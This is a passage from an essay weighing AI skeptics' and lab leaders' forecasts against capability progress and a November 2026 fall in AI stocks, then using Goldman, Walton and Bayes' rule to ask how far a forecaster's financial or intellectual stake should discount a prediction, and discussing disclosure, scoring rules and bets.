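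Zitron said in December 2024 that generative AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". That was already false by Epoch's measure, and models have improved further since. Anyone who expected LLMs to stop improving at about their 2024 level was far too pessimistic.

An index of tests can exaggerate progress if companies train their models to do well on tests. Luu, who does not defend Zitron, thinks the best-known AI tests are often flawed, so he prefers to cite visible changes, such as how much AI video improved between 2023 and 2025. He also reports that AI let him write a new search engine for text patterns with minutes of his own time, a project he thinks would once have cost more than a million dollars. Tests and experience both indicate progress, which makes the claim that AI has stalled very hard to defend.

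The index can't settle Marcus's claim that other techniques took over from pure scaling, or LeCun's claim that LLMs will stop short of human level. It is also weak evidence for either claim, because both allow almost any score below human level.

### The market fall of November 2026

Marcus has a better case on money, though some of his early forecasts missed. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), he wrote that the revenue "isn't there yet, and might never come", citing rumours that it was in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It did come, as Anthropic's $35 billion a year shows. In his next article he warned that no company would have much of a technical advantage, that prices would fall and that profits would be hard to find. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he says that all of this has happened, and few people would disagree with him about profits.

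Marcus's timing was worse. Around the end of 2025 he published an essay called *the ai bubble is all over now baby* and predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak. He had called Oracle's deal with OpenAI the peak in September 2025, and Oracle fell by about 61% over the next fourteen months. But Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, kept rising until 6 October 2026, when it was worth a record $5.78 trillion. Marcus had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so his forecast wasn't clearly wrong, but that caveat also makes it much less useful to an investor.

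The sharp fall in AI stocks began after the midterm elections of 3 November, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall to voters' support for limits on data centres. On 5 November Nvidia fell by 9.26%, an index of chip makers by about 12%, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index by 5.5% and the broader S&P 500 by 4.4%, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. That day Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped".

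Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid a scandal over a relationship with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy. He has since said he doesn't believe that she was a spy or that he gave her sensitive information. Nvidia had been lending to and investing in many of the companies that buy its chips, and investors now expected it to do less of both. In *Game over, man?*, published on 16 November, Marcus (2026) called Nvidia the "bank" that had been financing the boom. He also blamed the elections and the AI companies' lack of profits, and concluded that it "pretty much looks like game over" for the bubble.

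Prices kept falling for the rest of that week. On 20 November the Nasdaq lost another 5.28%, which wiped out its gains for the year. By then the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in six weeks, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell as low as $124.50, about half their highest price of the previous year, even though the company had just reported strong quarterly results.

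On 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* reports that the shares had their best day in 23 years and then lost much of the gain within two days. They have since recovered some of that loss. On 1 December Nvidia was about 34% below its record close, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Anthropic's shares, which had briefly dropped below their offer price of $83, closed that day at $110.76. The S&P 500 lost only about 2.6% in November. At the close on 2 December it was up 8.1% for the year and the Nasdaq was up 6.2%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026).

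Whether this counts as a burst bubble depends on the definition. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *is the ai industry in a bubble*, defines a bubble as a period when prices greatly exceed what the long-term fundamentals justify. It suggests using several financial measures to judge whether one has popped, including investment in building data centres. A one-third fall in Nvidia's share price is a serious loss, but one bad month isn't enough to confirm a forecast that generative AI would prove to be a dud. Spending on data centres would have to fall too. If that spending collapses, Marcus will look as though he was right early, but if shares pass their October record next year, most people will remember November as a correction.

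It is also unclear how much of the fall Marcus foresaw. He wrote of the Huang affair, "None of this was on my bingo card". He still deserves some credit, because he had long warned that Nvidia couldn't keep growing by selling chips to companies that lose money. But the recovery after Huang returned suggests that the scandal also caused much of the fall.

None of this supports the capability skeptics. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.35% on 30 November after an investment bank ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Luu had argued before the fall that even if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, the models they built would still change a great deal, and other people would get rich.

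### People with no skeptic's brand

Doubts about AI as a business are now common among people who have never made a living from expressing them. Gary Gensler, who ran the US Securities and Exchange Commission until 2025, said "It's already a bubble" and forecast a softer economy before November 2028, according to Tom's Guide's *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst*. The European Central Bank has warned about opaque debts and circular investments among AI companies. Gensler spoke only after prices had begun to fall, so he deserves less credit for foresight than Marcus. But his agreement makes it harder to dismiss the forecast as one that only a newsletter writer would believe.

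The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a large panel of experts on AI, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress in capabilities. Most of these experts have no paying audience that wants them to predict a stall. Some work in the industry or depend on its money, which should have pushed their forecasts toward faster progress.

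Earlier contests had similar results. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The forecasters, who were paid for accuracy, expected the best model to solve about 13%, and it solved about 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts on AI put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

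Skeptics may have underestimated AI progress for the same reason professional forecasters did, which has nothing to do with incentives. Most things change slowly, so forecasters learn to expect slow change. This usually serves them well, but it led them to underestimate how quickly AI would improve.

LeCun's and Marcus's forecasts about AGI aren't unusual. In June 2026 the institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to beat at least nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Many experts without a rival company or a newsletter would therefore agree with both men that AGI won't come in the next year or two.

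On this comparison, the lab leaders look worse than most skeptics, because Amodei and Musk erred in the opposite direction from the uninvolved experts, and in a way that suits their companies. The evidence is weak, because critics chose those forecasts for being wrong. Lab leaders also see models that outsiders don't, which could make them sincerely more hopeful, and they have often predicted the overall speed of progress more accurately than the experts.

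Zitron's error is harder to explain this way. The experts expected progress but underestimated it, while he said there was hardly any. He erred in the same direction as they did, but by much more, and his income from readers, his dislike of the industry or simple overconfidence would have to explain the difference. Nobody can yet measure that difference, because he and the experts have never answered the same questions at the same time.

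## How far a known interest should lower the weight of a forecast

If LeCun announces next month that LLMs have reached their limits, his stake in AMI Labs will be a reason to discount what he says, though it is much less clear by how much. Some of his critics would ignore him completely. People who want to drop the subject of motives, such as May, would look only at his arguments, since a sound argument stays sound whatever its author hopes to gain. But a forecast often comes with very little argument to assess.

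### Arguments and testimony

Someone who can check an argument's premises and see that the conclusion follows doesn't need to know who made it. Testimony is different, because the listener accepts it on trust. Marcus claims that a simple network trained only on even numbers will mishandle odd ones, and any programmer can check this by training one. His forecast that AGI won't arrive in 2027 is mostly testimony, at least for a reader who can't evaluate his reasons.

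Many claims about AI combine parts that readers can check with parts they must take on trust. Readers can check LeCun's arithmetic when he compares the amount of data a small child sees with all the text on the internet. But most have to trust him about how much data the optic nerve carries, and his conclusion that text alone will never be enough depends on a view of learning that other specialists dispute.

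In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. An expert's argument usually contains many statements that a novice can't check, and the novice also can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, agrees that novices have little hope of settling such questions for themselves, because training gives experts a large advantage. The advice to judge the argument rather than the person is therefore good for machine learning researchers but much less useful to everyone else.

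Goldman suggests that novices compare experts by how they perform in debate, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials and interests they have, and how well their past claims turned out. He thinks the track record may be the best guide. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who never manages to, but debate is a riskier guide because a quick, smooth reply may only show practice, which Marcus, Zitron and Altman have all had plenty of.

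A novice can check a track record because a claim that only experts can judge today may be obvious to everyone later. Goldman's example is a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Few people can evaluate it now, but anyone in the city on that day can check it by looking up. A forecast about AI can be checked in the same way if it has a date and describes something that ordinary people would recognise.

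Goldman is cautious about judging experts by their interests. He says a novice should trust one expert over another if there is excellent evidence that the second is biased, no such evidence about the first, and nothing else to go on. Those conditions rarely hold in arguments about AI. LeCun and Amodei both have companies, and the public can also consider years of their earlier forecasts.

Even when an interest justifies giving a forecast less weight, people often lower the weight too far. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Douglas Walton (2010) discusses a parent who smokes and tells her child that smoking is unhealthy. The child replies that her argument is worthless because she smokes herself. Her behaviour gives him some reason to doubt her sincerity, but he is wrong to dismiss the argument, because the medical evidence is the same whoever presents it.

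Walton gives several questions to ask about any attack on a speaker, and two of them would improve most arguments about AI skeptics. The first is whether the claim depends on the speaker's credibility. The second is whether the critic wants people to reject the claim or only to give it less weight.

Walton also discusses a charge of hypocrisy in which a hunter, accused of cruelty for killing animals for sport, asks why his critic eats meat. Walton cites the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, who replied that the comparison would hold only if the critic butchered animals for amusement. The charge that Zitron condemns AI while promoting AI companies has the same weakness if those companies sell something other than the generative AI he condemns.

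### Putting a number on the discount

Walton's questions can establish that a claim deserves less weight, but not how much less. Bayes' rule can. Let *p* be the chance a listener gives to a stall before she hears a forecast. Let *a* be the chance that the speaker would forecast a stall if one were really coming, and *b* the chance that he would forecast one if it weren't. Once he forecasts a stall, her probability should be

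*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

How much a skeptic's forecast should change a reader's view depends only on the ratio of two probabilities: that he would make the forecast if it were true, and that he would make it if it were false. If they are equal, the forecast should not change her view.

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability that a stall is coming. An independent expert forecasts a stall 80% of the time when one is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't, so his forecast should raise the reader's probability to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%. A committed skeptic forecasts a stall 95% of the time when one is coming and 85% when it isn't, so his forecast should raise it from 30% to only 32%. A lab leader denies a stall 90% of the time when one is coming and 98% when it isn't, so his denial should lower it from 30% to 28%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how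 the discount works. The table adds what happens when the skeptic and the lab leader say the opposite of what people expect.

| What the listener hears | How often he says it if a stall is coming | How often he says it if not | Her new probability of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert forecasts a stall | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Committed skeptic forecasts a stall | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| Lab leader denies a stall | 90% | 98% | 28% |
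| Committed skeptic denies a stall | 5% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Lab leader forecasts a stall | 10% | 2% | 68% |

The skeptic's forecast is still weak evidence for a stall. An ordinary stake in a forecast doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. For that, the speaker has to be more likely to make the forecast when it's false than when it's true. This can happen with a chief executive who talks about AGI mainly when sales are disappointing.

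Forecasts that go against the forecaster's interest deserve far more attention. A lab leader who forecast a stall would persuade a listener more than an independent expert could, because a lab leader would rarely say so without a strong reason. Nadella and Pichai's statements that the field would probably need new breakthroughs matter for this reason, as does Marcus's praise for Claude Code. Marcus weakened the effect, though, by claiming its success as support for his own theory.

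The size of a stake matters only if it changes *a* or *b*. Amodei's shares are worth far more than any newsletter, but the skeptic and the lab leader in the example each move the listener by about two percentage points. The listener might decide that billions of dollars would make a lab leader less candid, so that he would deny a coming stall 97% of the time instead of 90%. His denial should then lower her probability of a stall from 30% to 29.8%. An even larger stake could at most eliminate that 0.2-point drop.

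A stake often comes with knowledge, which is a reason to give a forecast more weight. A lab leader sees unreleased models and may learn of a stall before anyone else. If he would admit a stall 30% of the time instead of 10%, his denial should lower the listener's probability of a stall to 23%. Scott Alexander points out in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) that people have no clear rule for whether to trust the most affected party less, for being biased, or more, for being better informed. When a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher looks like the biased one, but it would be pretty bad to discount a Jew's opinion in a debate with King Edward over whether to expel the Jews from England. Alexander expects most people to choose whichever rule suits their own side. Writing down *a* and *b* won't stop them from doing that, but it lets other people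 see the numbers and object to them.

Listening to both sides may help less than people hope. If the skeptic forecasts a stall, the lab leader denies it, and neither has influenced the other, the listener ends up putting the chance of a stall at about 31%.

If ten committed skeptics independently forecast a stall, their small effects add up, and the listener should raise her estimate to 57%. But Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. In his extreme case, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. If nine of the ten skeptics merely repeat the tenth, the listener's estimate should stay at 32%. People who cite Zitron for the claim that OpenAI's finances don't add up therefore provide no further evidence for it, and neither do employees who repeat their chief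 executive's date for AGI.

### Where real numbers could come from

To estimate *a* and *b* for a real person, a researcher would have to start with a list of events, such as 50 AI products and funding rounds. The researcher could then decide by a fixed standard which ones disappointed and look up what the skeptic had said about each. The share of the disappointments the skeptic forecast would give *a*, and the share of the successes the skeptic wrongly expected to fail would give *b*. Luu instead started with Zitron's predictions, which makes sense for judging their accuracy but leaves out every product that succeeded or failed without a prediction from him.

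This estimate would still be rough. Stalls in the whole field are too rare to provide a useful sample, so smaller disappointments have to stand in for them, and someone might judge single products well and the field badly. The samples would also be small. If ten products disappointed and the skeptic had forecast nine of those disappointments, the true rate at which he forecasts them could plausibly be anything from about 60% to 98%.

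Comparing groups is easier. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that the nonprofit analyses were all correct, that the company analyses covered equally good drugs, and that the companies never condemned a drug unfairly. Then 38 of every 100 drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion, but only 5 received one from company analyses. If a company analysis did not reach an unfavourable conclusion, the chance that the drug did not deserve one would rise only from 62% to 62/95, or 65%. A listener learns about as little from the committed skeptic's forecast.

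However, companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs they already expected to do well. This selection effect would make the company analyses look more biased than they were. A comparison of AI forecasters with and without a stake would have the same problem.

The independent expert's numbers may overstate his reliability as well. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. He had argued earlier that their judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true. If the independent expert forecasts a stall 60% of the time when one is coming and 40% when it isn't, his forecast should raise the listener's probability from 30% to only 39%. The committed skeptic's 32% then looks much less bad.

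### Declaring interests

A listener can't allow for an interest she doesn't know about, so one remedy is for forecasters to declare theirs. Medical researchers routinely declare money from drug companies, but they disagree about whether to declare interests that don't involve money.

Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that financial and nonfinancial interests should not be treated alike. There is good evidence that company money biases research. Every researcher has beliefs, training and experience, and can't get rid of them the way one can sell shares. Bero and Grundy worry that calling these conflicts of interest would distract people from financial conflicts and exclude researchers with useful points of view.

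In *Disclosures in Nutrition Research* (2018), John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski argued that nutrition researchers should disclose more, including relevant advocacy and even what they prefer to eat. Many of these researchers are committed to a particular diet, and some write popular books about their opinions.

AI commentary has a similar market for books and strong opinions. Both sides of the medical dispute would probably want Marcus and Zitron to declare their newsletter income, because it is money. LeCun's research before AMI Labs existed is a harder case. Bero and Grundy could say that his preference for world models is a scientific opinion, while Ioannidis and Trepanowski could answer that someone who reads one interview may not know that he has spent years on a competing approach. A sentence disclosing this seems worth adding, as long as no editor treats it as a reason to leave LeCun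 out.

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander accepts that mentioning a bias is fair when it is surprising news, when someone can quantify it, or when there is an unbiased alternative. People who follow AI already know about LeCun's company. Altman's indirect holding in OpenAI was worth reporting because he had told senators that he had no equity.

Luu, who is neither a prominent skeptic nor a lab leader, declared his interests before he criticised Zitron. He disclosed his index funds and some early-stage investments with relatively little in AI. He also said that he didn't work for an AI lab or a lab's supplier, and that he had once failed a phone interview at a lab. Readers might want to know about the interview because it could have left him with a grudge, though it isn't a financial interest.

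Skeptics and lab leaders have disclosed some of their interests. Marcus has admitted to having a stake in the outcome, Zitron has described his rules about clients, and Anthropic's prospectus revealed its founders' holdings. A fuller declaration would give the approximate share of a person's income that depends on commentary about AI and list their direct and indirect holdings, clients, book contracts and any research programme that competes with the one under discussion.

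Disclosure can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was higher. When the experimenters disclosed this arrangement, those advisers exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A forecaster who has declared an interest might likewise feel free to exaggerate more.

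### Dates, bets and agreed tests

Other remedies try to make exaggeration costly. If forecasters publish dated probabilities, anyone can score them later. Someone who believes that a stall has probability *p* but publishes *q* can expect a Brier score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when she publishes what she believes, so any exaggeration makes her expected score worse. But if she believes 30% and publishes 60%, she adds only 0.09 to her expected score, which won't deter a writer who cares more about subscribers. Scoring also can't make her more honest if her stake has already changed what she believes, because then she believes the 60% she publishes.

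A second, anonymous forecast could help separate these cases. If a skeptic put the chance of a stall at 60% publicly and 30% anonymously, the gap would be a fair measure of how much he adjusts his public forecast for his audience. If he said 60% both times, he would probably be sincere, though his audience could still have shaped his belief.

Public bets put money behind a forecast, but seldom enough to outweigh the forecaster's other interests. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress will stall, and bets $1,000 at even odds that it will. She expects to lose $400, but if the publicity brings her six new subscribers at $70 a year, she earns $420 from them in the first year. For a lab leader the sums are trivial, since losing $1 million would cost Amodei about 0.005% of his fortune. The odds can also be so favourable that accepting them is weak evidence of what the bettor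 believes, as in Marcus's bet with Brundage. Some bets may serve as insurance, since a writer whose readers would leave if AI succeeded might sensibly bet on its success to offset some of the lost income.

Agreeing on a test in advance stops people from reinterpreting the result after seeing it. Before OpenAI releases its next model, Marcus could name the score that the model would need, with its tools switched off, to convince him that the networks themselves had improved, and OpenAI's researchers could name the score that would convince them that the networks had not. Such tests are most useful when the two sides expect very different results, but those are hard to find, as superforecasters and AI experts discovered in their long debate about catastrophe.

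Publishing a test also lets companies train their models to pass it without improving at much else. Judges can keep the questions secret until the test, but then both sides have to trust the judges, and few people both know enough to judge and have nothing to gain from the result.
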